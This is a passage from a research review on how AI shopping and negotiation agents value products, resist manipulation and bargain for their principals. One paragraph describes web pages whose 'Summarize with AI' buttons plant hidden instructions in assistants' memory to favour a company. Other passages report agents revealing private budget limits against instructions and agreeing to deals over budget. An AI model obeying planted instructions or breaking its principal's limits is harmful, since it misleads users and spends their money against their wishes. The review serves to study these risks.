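An effect like this doesn't harm the principal if the tools are equally good, so Wang also attached the praise to tools that couldn't do the task. Choosing one of these clearly harms the principal, whatever their tastes, because the job doesn't get done. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong country or language. But when the tool fell short on a numerical limit, praise raised the share of choices it received from 16% to 51% for GPT-5.4-nano and from 0% to 21% for GPT-5.4-mini. With a 300 MB file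 to handle, GPT-5.4-nano chose a tool with a 5 MB limit over one with a 2 GB limit 80% of the time when the 5 MB tool was praised, and half the time when it wasn't.

The combined praise also worked on three kinds of task that Wang had held back until the analysis was settled, with effects of 35 and 31 points. On those tasks, none of the four kinds of praise had a statistically clear effect on its own.

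Wang also worked out why providers would keep writing praise. In a directory with two tools, suppose praise multiplies the odds of being chosen by κ. If only one provider uses it, that provider's share is:

share = κ ÷ (κ + 1)

For GPT-5.4-nano, κ was about 23, so the provider's share would be about 96% instead of 50%. That gain equals 92% of the provider's original traffic, and praise is profitable if it costs less than the extra traffic is worth. If the rival already uses praise, adding it raises the provider's share from 4% to 50%, which is an equally large gain. Both providers therefore pay for praise and still end up with half the traffic each. The agent then can't use praise to judge which tool is better, just as a buyer can't learn anything from a high opening price once every seller uses one.

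Sellers may influence the market through their wording without planning to. In the experimental market of *Toolflation* (2026), language models wrote listings for real tools under a neutral instruction, but they optimised the descriptions anyway and distorted the market.

### A simulated market with a platform and sellers

A platform that ranks products and the sellers who describe them might both learn to exploit the same shopping agents. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) models a market with one platform, six sellers and one shopping agent. The platform chooses how much sellers' payments count in the ranking and which products get badges. Sellers choose how much to pay and how heavily to manipulate their descriptions. The platform and sellers learn by trial and error which choices earn them the most, without ever communicating.

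The agent is a formula and not a language model:

score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses

A place in the top three adds 0.90 to a product's score, and first place adds another 0.40. Badges and manipulated descriptions also raise the score, and manipulation raises it more in visible positions. The agent is more likely to pick products with higher scores. The principal's gain is the quality of the chosen product minus its price. The table gives the average over 100 simulations.

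| Who learns | Principal's gain | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When both sides learn, the principal loses more than twice the 17.4% that the separate effects add up to. The loss is larger because a platform that ranks by payment lets sellers of poor products buy the positions where manipulation works best. The extra loss almost disappeared when Affonso removed the agent's biases.

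The gain when only sellers learn is more surprising. It seems to arise because the platform still ranks by quality in this case. The heaviest manipulation adds up to 1.5 to a product's score near the top of the list and as little as 0.45 lower down, so it pushes the agent towards the best products even if every seller uses it. Affonso's explanation, that sellers of better products earn more per sale and can spend more on their descriptions, is less likely because manipulating a description costs nothing in the model's profit formula.

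The platform makes a modest gain, while the sellers' profits fall because they pay for positions. Prices are fixed in the model, so the principal loses only by getting worse products.

All these results come from simulation, and experiments with language models and people only inspired the bonuses. The simulated agent also gives price very little weight. With a bonus of 0.90 for a top-three position and a price weight of 0.30, a product in the top three could cost 3.0 more before losing its advantage, yet the most expensive product in the market costs 0.49. A top position is therefore worth over six times the highest price, whereas Allouah and colleagues' August 2025 estimates ranged from 17% to 113% of the price. Affonso calls the chosen values conservative. The simulation supports the idea that a platform's ranking can determine whether sellers' tricks hurt buyers, but its percentages do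 not reliably indicate losses in a real shop.

### Evidence from real companies

None of these studies observed real sellers adjusting their wording to profit from real shopping agents. Wang came closest, with a small preliminary test of listings that companies had published. GPT-5.4-mini chose Brave Search's listing over DuckDuckGo's 97.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 split its choices evenly. The products and brands also differ, so the wording may not explain GPT-5.4-mini's preference. *A Cue's Hidden Price* cites a 2024 experiment by Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr in which specially written web pages made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products, but the researchers wrote those pages.

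Companies have also tried to steer assistants more crudely, with hidden instructions. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes web pages whose "Summarize with AI" buttons contain an instruction to recommend a particular company in later conversations. When someone clicks the button, their assistant can save the instruction to its memory. According to PYMNTS's *How Hidden Prompts Are Influencing Enterprise AI Systems*, Microsoft found more than 50 such instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries over 60 days.

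This shows that ordinary businesses are willing to manipulate the advice an AI gives. But a hidden command works because the assistant obeys it, not because rewording the same facts changes how it values them. These figures also count attempts rather than sales. Real customers have also talked a selling agent into discounts, a case that belongs with the trials of AI-run shops.

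## Whether a model's valuations form one stable ranking

A price-equivalent measures one preference at a time, such as how much a best-seller claim is worth to a model. It doesn't show whether the model's choices among many products fit a single ranking. If they don't, a trader might be able to lead the model through a cycle of swaps, like the one from A to C to B and back to A, without changing any product's description.

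### Reading utilities from probabilities

A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and then drawing the next token at random, with higher scores making a token more likely. When a prompt allows only the answers "A" and "B", the choice depends on the scores of those two letters. The softmax formula turns scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(uⱼ ÷ τ) over all tokens j

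Here uᵢ is the score of token i, and τ is the temperature. The odds of A over B are exp((u_A − u_B) ÷ τ). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 at a temperature of 1 and 7.4 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5.

Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that economists already use this formula. It is the conditional logit model that Allouah and colleagues fitted to purchases in their mock shop. Economists normally have to infer utilities from choices, but with an open model anyone can read the scores directly. The gap between two scores gives both the direction and the strength of a preference.

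Treating scores as utilities is still an assumption. Scores from one prompt always have an order, so they can't show circular preferences. Testing the assumption requires checking whether scores from separate prompts agree.

### Six tests with investment portfolios

In their July 2026 study, Buchanan and Foster ran such tests on twelve models, which had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Each prompt offered portfolios for the year, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. They read the scores of the seven open models and estimated the answer probabilities of the five proprietary ones, mostly by asking the same question 20 to 50 times.

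The models did well on three of the six tests. Most put nearly all their probability on the letters offered, although Llama 3.1 70B put a quarter of it elsewhere. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it. When the researchers gradually improved a portfolio from worse than a rival to better, the models switched to preferring it. The table gives the scores for the other three tests, where 1 is perfect.

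| Model | Identical options | Transitivity | Irrelevant third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
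| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |

The first column shows how models choose between two identical portfolios labelled with different letters. A model scores 1 if it picks each letter equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one.

The transitivity score is how often a model that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Random choices would score 0.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in one case out of seven, though some of its failures may be due to chance, because 25 answers per pair are too few to reliably settle a near-tie.

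The last column tests the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that adding a third option doesn't change the relative odds of the first two. Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio C that was plainly worse than both A and B. If D is the resulting change in the logarithm of the odds of A over B, the score is:

index = 2 ÷ (1 + exp(|D|))

A score of 0.920 means the odds change by a factor of about 1.2, a score of 0.503 means a factor of 3, and Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means a factor of 15.

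The same proportional change in preference lowers the index more for decisive models, though. One extra percentage point of expected return moved Gemma 4's log odds by about 1.5 and Llama 3.1 8B's by only 0.04. If two portfolios' utilities differed by two points and the third option halved each model's preference between them, Gemma 4 would score 0.37 and Llama 0.98. Llama's good score may therefore mostly reflect weak preferences. Decisiveness doesn't fully explain the differences in score, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was nearly as decisive as Gemma 4 and scored 0.802.

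### When an unstable preference costs money

Buchanan and Foster argue that the very low scores in the first column have no economic consequence, because if A and B are the same portfolio, the principal ends up with the same thing whichever letter the model picks. This is right for exact copies, but their claim that position matters only for exact copies is too strong. In a further test on the seven open models, they swapped the order of the options and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. This happened in 42% of comparisons designed to be ties, 14% of those that traded return against risk, and none of those where one portfolio was plainly better.

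A change in the strength of a model's preference matters only if it changes what the model chooses. Suppose adding a third option divides the odds of A over B by three. If the odds were 1,000 to 1, the model still picks A over B 99.7% of the time. But if they were 3 to 2, A's share against B falls from 60% to 33%, and a principal who would be $10 better off with A loses $2.67 on average. The principal may care much more about the difference between A and B than the model's near-even odds suggest.

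A seller could try to cause such a shift by listing a decoy, marketers' term for a third product that nobody should buy. The portfolio experiment included no sellers, and the shift can also favour the better product.

Rewording the question or changing its layout altered some rankings more seriously. Buchanan and Foster summarised each model's choices with this utility:

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. β was positive for all twelve models but varied nearly fourfold between them. For Ministral 3 8B it was 0.01136 with the original prompt, but 0.00435 both when the researchers reworded the prompt and when they set out the options as a compact list. Consider a choice between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 35%. By the formula, Ministral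 prefers the safe portfolio with the original prompt (3.6 against −3.6) and the risky one with either alternative (4.5 against 6.0). Gemma 4's β changed much less across the three prompts. A model can thus rank portfolios almost without contradiction under one prompt and still rank them differently under another.

### Evidence for one ranking and for several

The claim that models have one coherent ranking is best known from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, February 2025). The researchers had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Circular preferences were rarer in more capable models,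 and the researchers concluded that coherent value systems emerge with scale.

Newer models' choices also largely fit a single ranking. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single fitted ranking predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices by seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5. The study also reports a gap between these stated preferences and the models' behavior.

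Mazeika and colleagues showed each pair of options in both orders and pooled the answers, and Buchanan and Foster corrected for order in their transitivity test. This is a sensible way to find an underlying ranking, but a shopping agent sees an offer in only one order, which the seller chooses. An agent that passes these tests could still be exploited by a trader who always lists first the item he wants to sell next.

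Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, reached a different conclusion in September 2026. Seven open models compared 50 jokes, 50 cities by population, 50 isotopes by half-life and 50 pedestrians in dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. The researchers tested for strong stochastic transitivity. If p(A, B) is the probability of choosing A over B, the condition is:

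if p(A, B) ≥ ½ and p(B, C) ≥ ½, then p(A, C) ≥ the larger of the two

A model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, it falls short by 20 percentage points, although its majority choices still rank A first, B second and C third.

Chawla and colleagues averaged these shortfalls and subtracted the amount they would expect from random noise around a single ranking. With wording and order held fixed, an excess remained in all 27 combinations of model and dataset they report. It ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. Some of the failures were circular preferences. For example, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive and the executive rather than an old woman, but it sacrificed the old woman rather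 than the athlete.

One proposed explanation for circular preferences is that a model holds several rankings and uses one of them for each answer. Majority voting can produce circular preferences in the same way. If a third of voters rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one, even though every voter's ranking is consistent. Several rankings together generally predicted choices held back for testing at least as well as a single ranking did.

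On factual questions, the extra rankings look more like confusion. Denver is the nineteenth-largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third in two of its inferred rankings and forty-first in the main one. An agent unsure how good a product is might value it erratically too.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. Buchanan and Foster's transitivity test and Mazeika and colleagues' count of preference cycles depend only on which option wins, whereas strong stochastic transitivity also depends on the margin. Gemma 4 31B, which was tested in two of the studies, scored 0.968 for transitivity among portfolios in one and had an excess shortfall of between 1 and 3 percentage points in the other. These results are compatible because both describe a model that ranks options in a mostly stable order but varies in how strongly it prefers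 one to another.

The stricter test also assumes that noise affects every item equally. Mazeika and colleagues' fitted model allows some outcomes to be noisier than others, and a single ranking with uneven noise can fail the test. For example, an item with a high but very uncertain value might beat a mediocre item 63% of the time and a poor item 75% of the time, even if the mediocre item beats the poor one almost always. So not all of the failures reported by Chawla and colleagues need several rankings to explain them. True circles, in which each item wins most of its comparisons with the next, are harder to reconcile with a single ranking.

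The excess also depends on what the model is comparing. Qwen 3.6 35B had almost no excess on city populations but 8.6 percentage points on the car dilemmas. Portfolios described by two numbers are more like the city comparisons, since a model can decide most of them with a rule. Goods whose value is a matter of taste may be more like the dilemmas.

Differences between models explain less. Gemma 4 31B did better than the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B on all four datasets, as Mazeika and colleagues would predict. But none of the models in the September study was larger than 35 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence about the largest ones. Lack of reasoning can't be the whole cause either, because the study included reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 14B. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, January 2026) found that models met the conditions of expected-utility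 theory more often with thinking switched on.

The cause of an agent's inconsistency may not matter much to a trader trying to exploit it, since random noise around a perfect ranking would be enough. The trader loses almost nothing when the agent refuses an offer, so he can repeat it. If the agent has a 5% chance of accepting a bad swap each time and forgets earlier offers, 20 offers will bring one acceptance on average.

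### Money values for waiting, walking and hunger

In June 2025, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues measured the prices that an agent might agree to on somebody's behalf (*Cash or Comfort?*). They told six models to act as a user's assistant and accept or refuse offers of money for an inconvenience, such as a delayed appointment. The price of an inconvenience is the reward that a model accepts half the time. The table gives these prices in euros.

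| Model | One-hour wait | 5 km walk | One-hour wait for food | One-hour wait, user writes in first person | One-hour wait, prompt in Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 2.57 | 2.15 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 1.64 | 4.19 | 0.92 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 4.03 | 5.93 | 4.41 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 22.25 | 23.18 | 2.49 | 10.88 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 2.84 | under 0.10 | 2.93 | over 1,000 |
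| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 8.57 | 52.47 | 6.74 | 29.99 |

The choice of assistant can determine whether a user waits in exchange for 20 cents or €11. Llama and Gemini accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1. These differences between models aren't inconsistencies, because nobody can know how much a stranger's time is worth.

The differences in the last two columns are harder to justify. GPT-4o's price for an hour fell by more than half when the user wrote in the first person, and doubled in Dutch. A business that wanted to delay the appointment would save €5.56 by dealing with the English-language assistant instead of the Dutch one. To exploit this difference, the business would need to know or change the language of the prompt, and the experiment translated the whole prompt, including the assistant's instructions.

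Some refusals were mistakes for almost any user. Most of the models sometimes refused money that required no wait, and one response described such an offer as suspicious. DeepSeek often refused rewards of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 but accepted nearby amounts. Asking the models to reason first removed much of this behaviour, but it also lowered the price of an hour for all six, from €7.95 to €0.55 for Mixtral. These models are old and newer ones may do better, but *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) still found large differences between models, and between paraphrases, in the amounts their choices implied.

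### Buying and selling the same item

People usually ask more for an object they own than they would pay to get it, which is called the endowment effect. Someone who would pay at most $3 for a mug but wouldn't sell it for less than $7 may miss good trades. However, no trader can use the gap to drain their money, because they neither buy nor sell at prices between $3 and $7.

The opposite gap is dangerous, because an agent that will pay $7 for the mug and sell it for $3 loses $4 each time a trader sells it the mug and buys it back. The agent that bought and sold the lamp lost money the same way, but in that case the trader had to change the description.

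Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, for buying and selling prices of the same objects under otherwise identical descriptions. Its average selling price was below its average buying price, which is dangerous because an agent that buys and resells at such prices loses money. Other reasoning models showed similar tendencies, and the gap remained when the question was asked in other ways. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful leads them to give fair prices instead of prices that favor their own side.

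The model named prices in a questionnaire but completed no trades, and the gap is an average over many objects, so it may not exist for every object. The model also wasn't acting on anyone's behalf. If instructed to get the best price for a particular user, it might set higher selling prices and lower buying prices, which would close the gap.

Another check is whether the amount an agent would pay to swap one item for another matches the difference between its valuations of the two. An agent that values one pair of headphones at $30 and another at $20 should pay $10 to upgrade from the second to the first. If it would pay $15, a seller can charge $20 for the cheaper pair and $15 for the upgrade, collecting $35 for headphones the agent values at $30. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (August 2026) ran this kind of check on models' estimates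 of what a person would pay. They concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers.

### How much a trader could take

Counting circles doesn't show how expensive they are. An agent with circular preferences among three nearly equal products might pay only a cent for each swap. The money pump index, which put the bread-and-milk buyer's loss at 20%, measures the size of the contradiction instead. For a cycle of purchases, it is:

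index = sum of (cost of the chosen basket − cost of the next basket in the cycle at the same prices) ÷ sum of the costs of the chosen baskets

Kader works through an example in which a buyer chose basket 1 on day 1, basket 2 on day 2 and basket 3 on day 3. The table shows what each basket cost at each day's prices.

| | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $11 | $8 | $15 |
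| Day 2 | $7 | $9 | $8 |
| Day 3 | $12 | $13 | $15 |

On day 1 the buyer paid $11 for basket 1 when basket 2 cost $3 less, and on day 2 paid $9 for basket 2 when basket 1 cost $2 less. The two choices imply opposite preferences. The index for this pair is (3 + 2) ÷ (11 + 9), or 25%. Days 2 and 3 form another contradictory pair, with an index of (1 + 2) ÷ (9 + 15), or 12.5%. All three days form a cycle with an index of (3 + 1 + 3) ÷ (11 + 9 + 15), or 20%. The average of the three indices is about 19%.

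The number of possible cycles grows rapidly with the number of purchases. Among 25 purchases there are more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten, so Kader estimates the average from a random sample.

Researchers have given language models budget problems of this type, but usually score the answers on an efficiency index, where 1 means no contradictions. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997, better than people in similar experiments. A score of 0.997 means, roughly, that the contradictions disappear if 0.3% of each budget can be wasted. The problems had only two goods and few budgets, so the model had little chance to contradict itself. In a later study by Wen, telling models to act as a specialist, such as a biotechnology expert, made them substantially less consistent. Results also depend on the model.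 In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a Llama model was less consistent than people when the choices involved risk.

No one appears to have published an experiment that runs a money pump against a language model and measures how much money it extracts. Buchanan and Foster warn that a counterparty could extract wealth from a model with circular preferences, but they didn't test this. The reversed gap between buying and selling prices would be the easiest weakness to test. An experimenter could give an agent $100, repeatedly sell it a mug and offer to buy the mug back for less, and count the rounds before it refused. Running the trades once in a single conversation and once in separate sessions would show whether remembering the previous trade is enough to stop the pump.

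## Bargaining against people and against stronger models

An agent that overpays, like the one that bought the bicycle for $95, may have agreed too readily, told the seller its limit, or conceded too fast because it planned badly. Overpaying therefore doesn't necessarily mean the agent is inconsistent. The table gives a test for each cause.

| Possible cause | What to change | Sign that this is the cause |
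|---|---|---|
| Valuation moves with irrelevant detail | The wording, with both limits fixed | The price moves |
| Eagerness to agree | The limits, so that no deal suits both sides | The agent agrees anyway |
| Disclosure of its limit | Stop the agent from stating the limit | The agent gets a better price |
| Weak planning | Add a planning step, with no new information | The agent gets a better price |

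Most experiments comparing models with people make none of these changes, so they are stronger evidence of who got the better deal than of the reasons for it.

### Equal totals from different offers

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value, between 10 cents and $1, for a chip of any other colour. Each player proposed three trades, and people kept their gains in real money. Groups of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro agents (May 2024 versions) then played the same games. So did groups of Bayesian agents, which are programs written for this game that estimate the other players' values and propose the trade with the highest expected gain.

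With three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and the best model groups achieved 62%. Across all versions of the game, the Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved only 42% to 45%.

People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for, and other people often refused. The models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. Some of these offers would have left the proposer worse off.

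The totals don't show what this generosity costs. Suppose one player values blue chips at 20 cents, another values them at 90 cents, and both value green chips at 50 cents. If the first sells two blue chips for two green ones, the first gains 60 cents and the second gains 80 cents. If the first accepts only one green chip, the first gains 10 cents and the second gains $1.30. The total is $1.40 either way. Every group in the study contained only one kind of player, so whatever one GPT-4o agent gave away went to another. The same offers could have been expensive against a person or a Bayesian agent.

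Qian and colleagues report that GPT-4o often missed better deals because it accepted earlier ones so readily. In one game, a player gained $1.80 by swapping nine red chips for nine blue ones, then couldn't take the next offer, worth $2.00, because it had only one red chip left. The researchers suggest that training on cooperative dialogues, passivity or a dislike of lopsided outcomes may be responsible, but acknowledge that their design can't separate limited reasoning from social norms. Prompting the models to draft several proposals and pick the best did not help much, which is some evidence that the problem isn't simply a lack of deliberation.

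### One house and two limits

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared people and models on a simpler bargain, the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer would pay at most $235,000 and the seller would accept no less than $225,000, and neither knew the other's limit. Four small OpenAI models each played both sides in 100 negotiations. The human results came from an earlier experiment.

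| Negotiators | Median price, free conversation | Median price, numbers only | Seller's share of surplus, free conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0% |

With GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-4o-mini on both sides, the seller's principal typically got nothing from the $10,000 surplus. Sellers' disclosure of their limits doesn't explain the prices well. In free conversation, sellers run by GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini often revealed their limits early, against their instructions, yet GPT-4.1-nano got the best price of any model. GPT-4o-mini got one of the worst, though Shah and colleagues don't list it among the models that disclosed in free conversation.

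The researchers also varied each side's alternatives and time pressure. A seller with another good offer and plenty of time should get a higher price than one with neither. For three of the four models, the median price was the same in both cases. With o4-mini, the seller in the weaker position got more, $235,000 compared with $226,300.

In all six of these scenarios, GPT-4.1-mini settled at $225,000 when the prompt left out the description of the house and its neighbourhood, and at $230,000 or more when the prompt included it. The description arguably should not have mattered, because it didn't change either side's limit. But it included facts that might suggest a fair price, so the difference is only weak evidence of inconsistency. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not bargain better, but four small models from one company are too narrow a sample to support that.

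### People facing a model directly

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports a March 2026 experiment in which 78 people in an Osaka laboratory divided 100 points with either another person or GPT-5.4. The first player proposes a split. The second can accept or make a counteroffer, and the first can then accept that or make a final offer. Each further stage multiplies the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

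If both players cared only about points, the first could keep everything at the final stage, worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36. The second player would therefore have to offer 60 at the second stage, since 0.6 × 60 = 36, and would keep 40, worth 0.4 × 40 = 16. So the first player would need to offer only about 16 at the start.

People offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to GPT-5.4, which nearly always offered 40 itself. People who moved first earned an average of 56.3 points against GPT-5.4, compared with 51.4 against a person, partly because fewer of their bargains failed. People who moved second earned 36.7 against GPT-5.4 and 38.0 against a person. On average across the two roles, people earned slightly more against GPT-5.4.

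GPT-5.4 wasn't too eager to agree. In a separate exercise, the researchers asked it 100 times how it would respond to each possible opening offer. It turned down 30 points in 38% of trials. When it refused an offer, it usually proposed keeping 40 points for itself. After the delay, those would be worth 16 points, 14 fewer than if it had accepted the 30.

These refusals look like mistakes, but they also make low offers unprofitable. The table combines the measured acceptance rates with two assumptions: GPT-5.4 answers every refused offer by offering the person 60 points, worth 36, and the person accepts.

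| Offer to GPT-5.4 | Acceptance rate | Person's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30% | 48.0 |
| 30 | 62% | 57.1 |
| 34 | 84% | 61.2 |
| 38 | 98% | 61.5 |

A person who knew these rates would offer GPT-5.4 more than twice the 16 points that a purely self-interested player should accept. Whether these refusals hurt a principal therefore depends on whether counterparties learn to expect them.

People also accepted more of GPT-5.4's low offers when they thought somebody could benefit from its earnings. They accepted 97.6% of its opening offers below 50 when its points could determine another participant's payment, compared with 86.0% when nobody benefited. Commercial agents act on someone's behalf, so GPT-5.4's results when nobody benefited may understate what such an agent could obtain.

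Fu and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which people acting as retailers bargained with language-model suppliers over wholesale price and quantity. The results mostly resembled those of bargaining between people. But when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, the model suppliers obtained higher wholesale prices and more of the surplus.

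GPT-5 was a stronger opponent for people in *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, February 2026), a study with business students who had just taken a negotiation course. When GPT-5 bought a property from a student, it captured an average of 60.3% of the surplus. Immediately before a hiring negotiation with several issues, the researchers coached the students on that type of negotiation. The students captured 53.8% of the surplus, but the difference from an even split could be due to chance.

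The property result may overstate GPT-5's skill, because GPT-5 was always the buyer. If the scenario favoured buyers, a human buyer might also have taken more than half. The hiring negotiation avoids this problem because students played both roles.

### Weaker agents and 100 products

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 100 real products (cars, electronic devices and properties) and had nine models bargain over 50 of them. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model. Both sides received the retail price, but only the seller received the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer received its budget.

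The researchers then treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and compared results over 39 bargains that every pairing had completed.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Average payment compared with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
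| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

The 14.1% that Zhu, Sun and colleagues describe as lost profit is, by their own figures, the fall in the price received. The percentage loss of profit would be larger. If an item costs the seller $70 and a strong agent would sell it for $100, a price of $86 reduces the profit from $30 to $16, or by about 47%. The average payment is over $1.2 million in every pairing, so expensive properties probably dominate these percentages.

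The comparison and Ríos and colleagues' matches between models both measure how much is lost by using a weaker model, but neither identifies the cause. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, said in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) that stronger agents can exploit weaker ones. However, a weaker agent can lose this way without making inconsistent choices. The next section covers Project Deal, a trial with real goods.

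In transcripts where buyers had budgets 20% above the retail price, some sellers asked for the budget early on. Many buyers revealed it, even though their prompt told them to keep it private unless disclosure was necessary. Because the sellers then based their offers on that number, some buyers paid more than the retail price. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid in this way.

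Buyers with larger budgets also settled for smaller discounts, and the average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between budget levels. Part of this difference is automatic. If a laptop sells for $1,000 and the buyer's budget is $800, every deal within budget has a discount of at least 20%. The rest could be a real inconsistency, since a principal who wants the lowest price gains nothing from an agent that haggles less because more money is available. The fairest comparison is between budgets at and above the retail price, where neither budget forces a discount.

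*Talking terms* (Kirshner, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result for supply contracts between model agents. Making agents believe their costs were higher than they were could improve the supplier's result while leaving the retailer and the supply chain as a whole worse off. A principal might therefore get a better price by giving its agent a stricter limit than the true one, at the risk of losing some worthwhile deals.

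Some buyer agents broke their instructions by going over budget. Stanford HAI gives the example of an agent that had $500 to spend and agreed to pay $900 for a $1,000 iPhone. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget at a rate of 11.8%, GPT-3.5 at 6.3% and GPT-4o-mini at 0.4%. o3 was the best bargainer overall, but it went over budget more often than GPT-4o-mini, at a rate of 2.7%. All the violations occurred with budgets below the retail price, where the right response was often to walk away.

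Other agents kept haggling after the seller had stated a final price, until a 30-round limit ended the negotiation. Qwen2.5-7B did this especially often when its budget was low. Because the same model also sometimes accepted deals it should have refused, its problem looks more like poor judgement of when a deal is possible than a steady eagerness to agree.

### Stronger models and better deals

A stronger model doesn't always get more for its principal. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract experiment, GPT-5.2's deals were more balanced than those of smaller OpenAI models and gave the seller more of the surplus. Doubling the retail price made the smaller models' deals more favourable to buyers but barely changed GPT-5.2's. Liang and Xu conclude that a company buying supplies does not necessarily gain by using a more capable model. But a seller's share can rise because the buyer concedes more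 or because the seller bargains harder, and the shares alone don't show which happened.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues tested planning more directly in a tournament among 13 models. They ran each model with and without prompts for tracking the negotiation and planning each round. In a job negotiation where both sides could gain by trading concessions, they measured what share of the largest possible joint surplus two copies of the same model achieved.

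| Negotiators | Without planning prompts | With planning prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 86% |
| People | 87% | not tested |

The gains for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are good evidence that weak planning had limited their results, since the prompts gave them no new facts about the other side. But a larger joint surplus doesn't necessarily mean a larger share for any one principal. In matches between different models, the prompts helped the weaker models most. Arithmetic seems to matter less than one might expect, since Gemini 2.5 Flash got only 12% of its calculations right but still finished in the middle of the ranking.

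Instructions can also change how a given model bargains. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) describes a competition in which participants wrote prompts for agents that then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, and dominant ones were especially good at claiming value. A model that concedes a lot under a plain prompt may therefore concede less under a better one.

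### A counterparty that follows a formula

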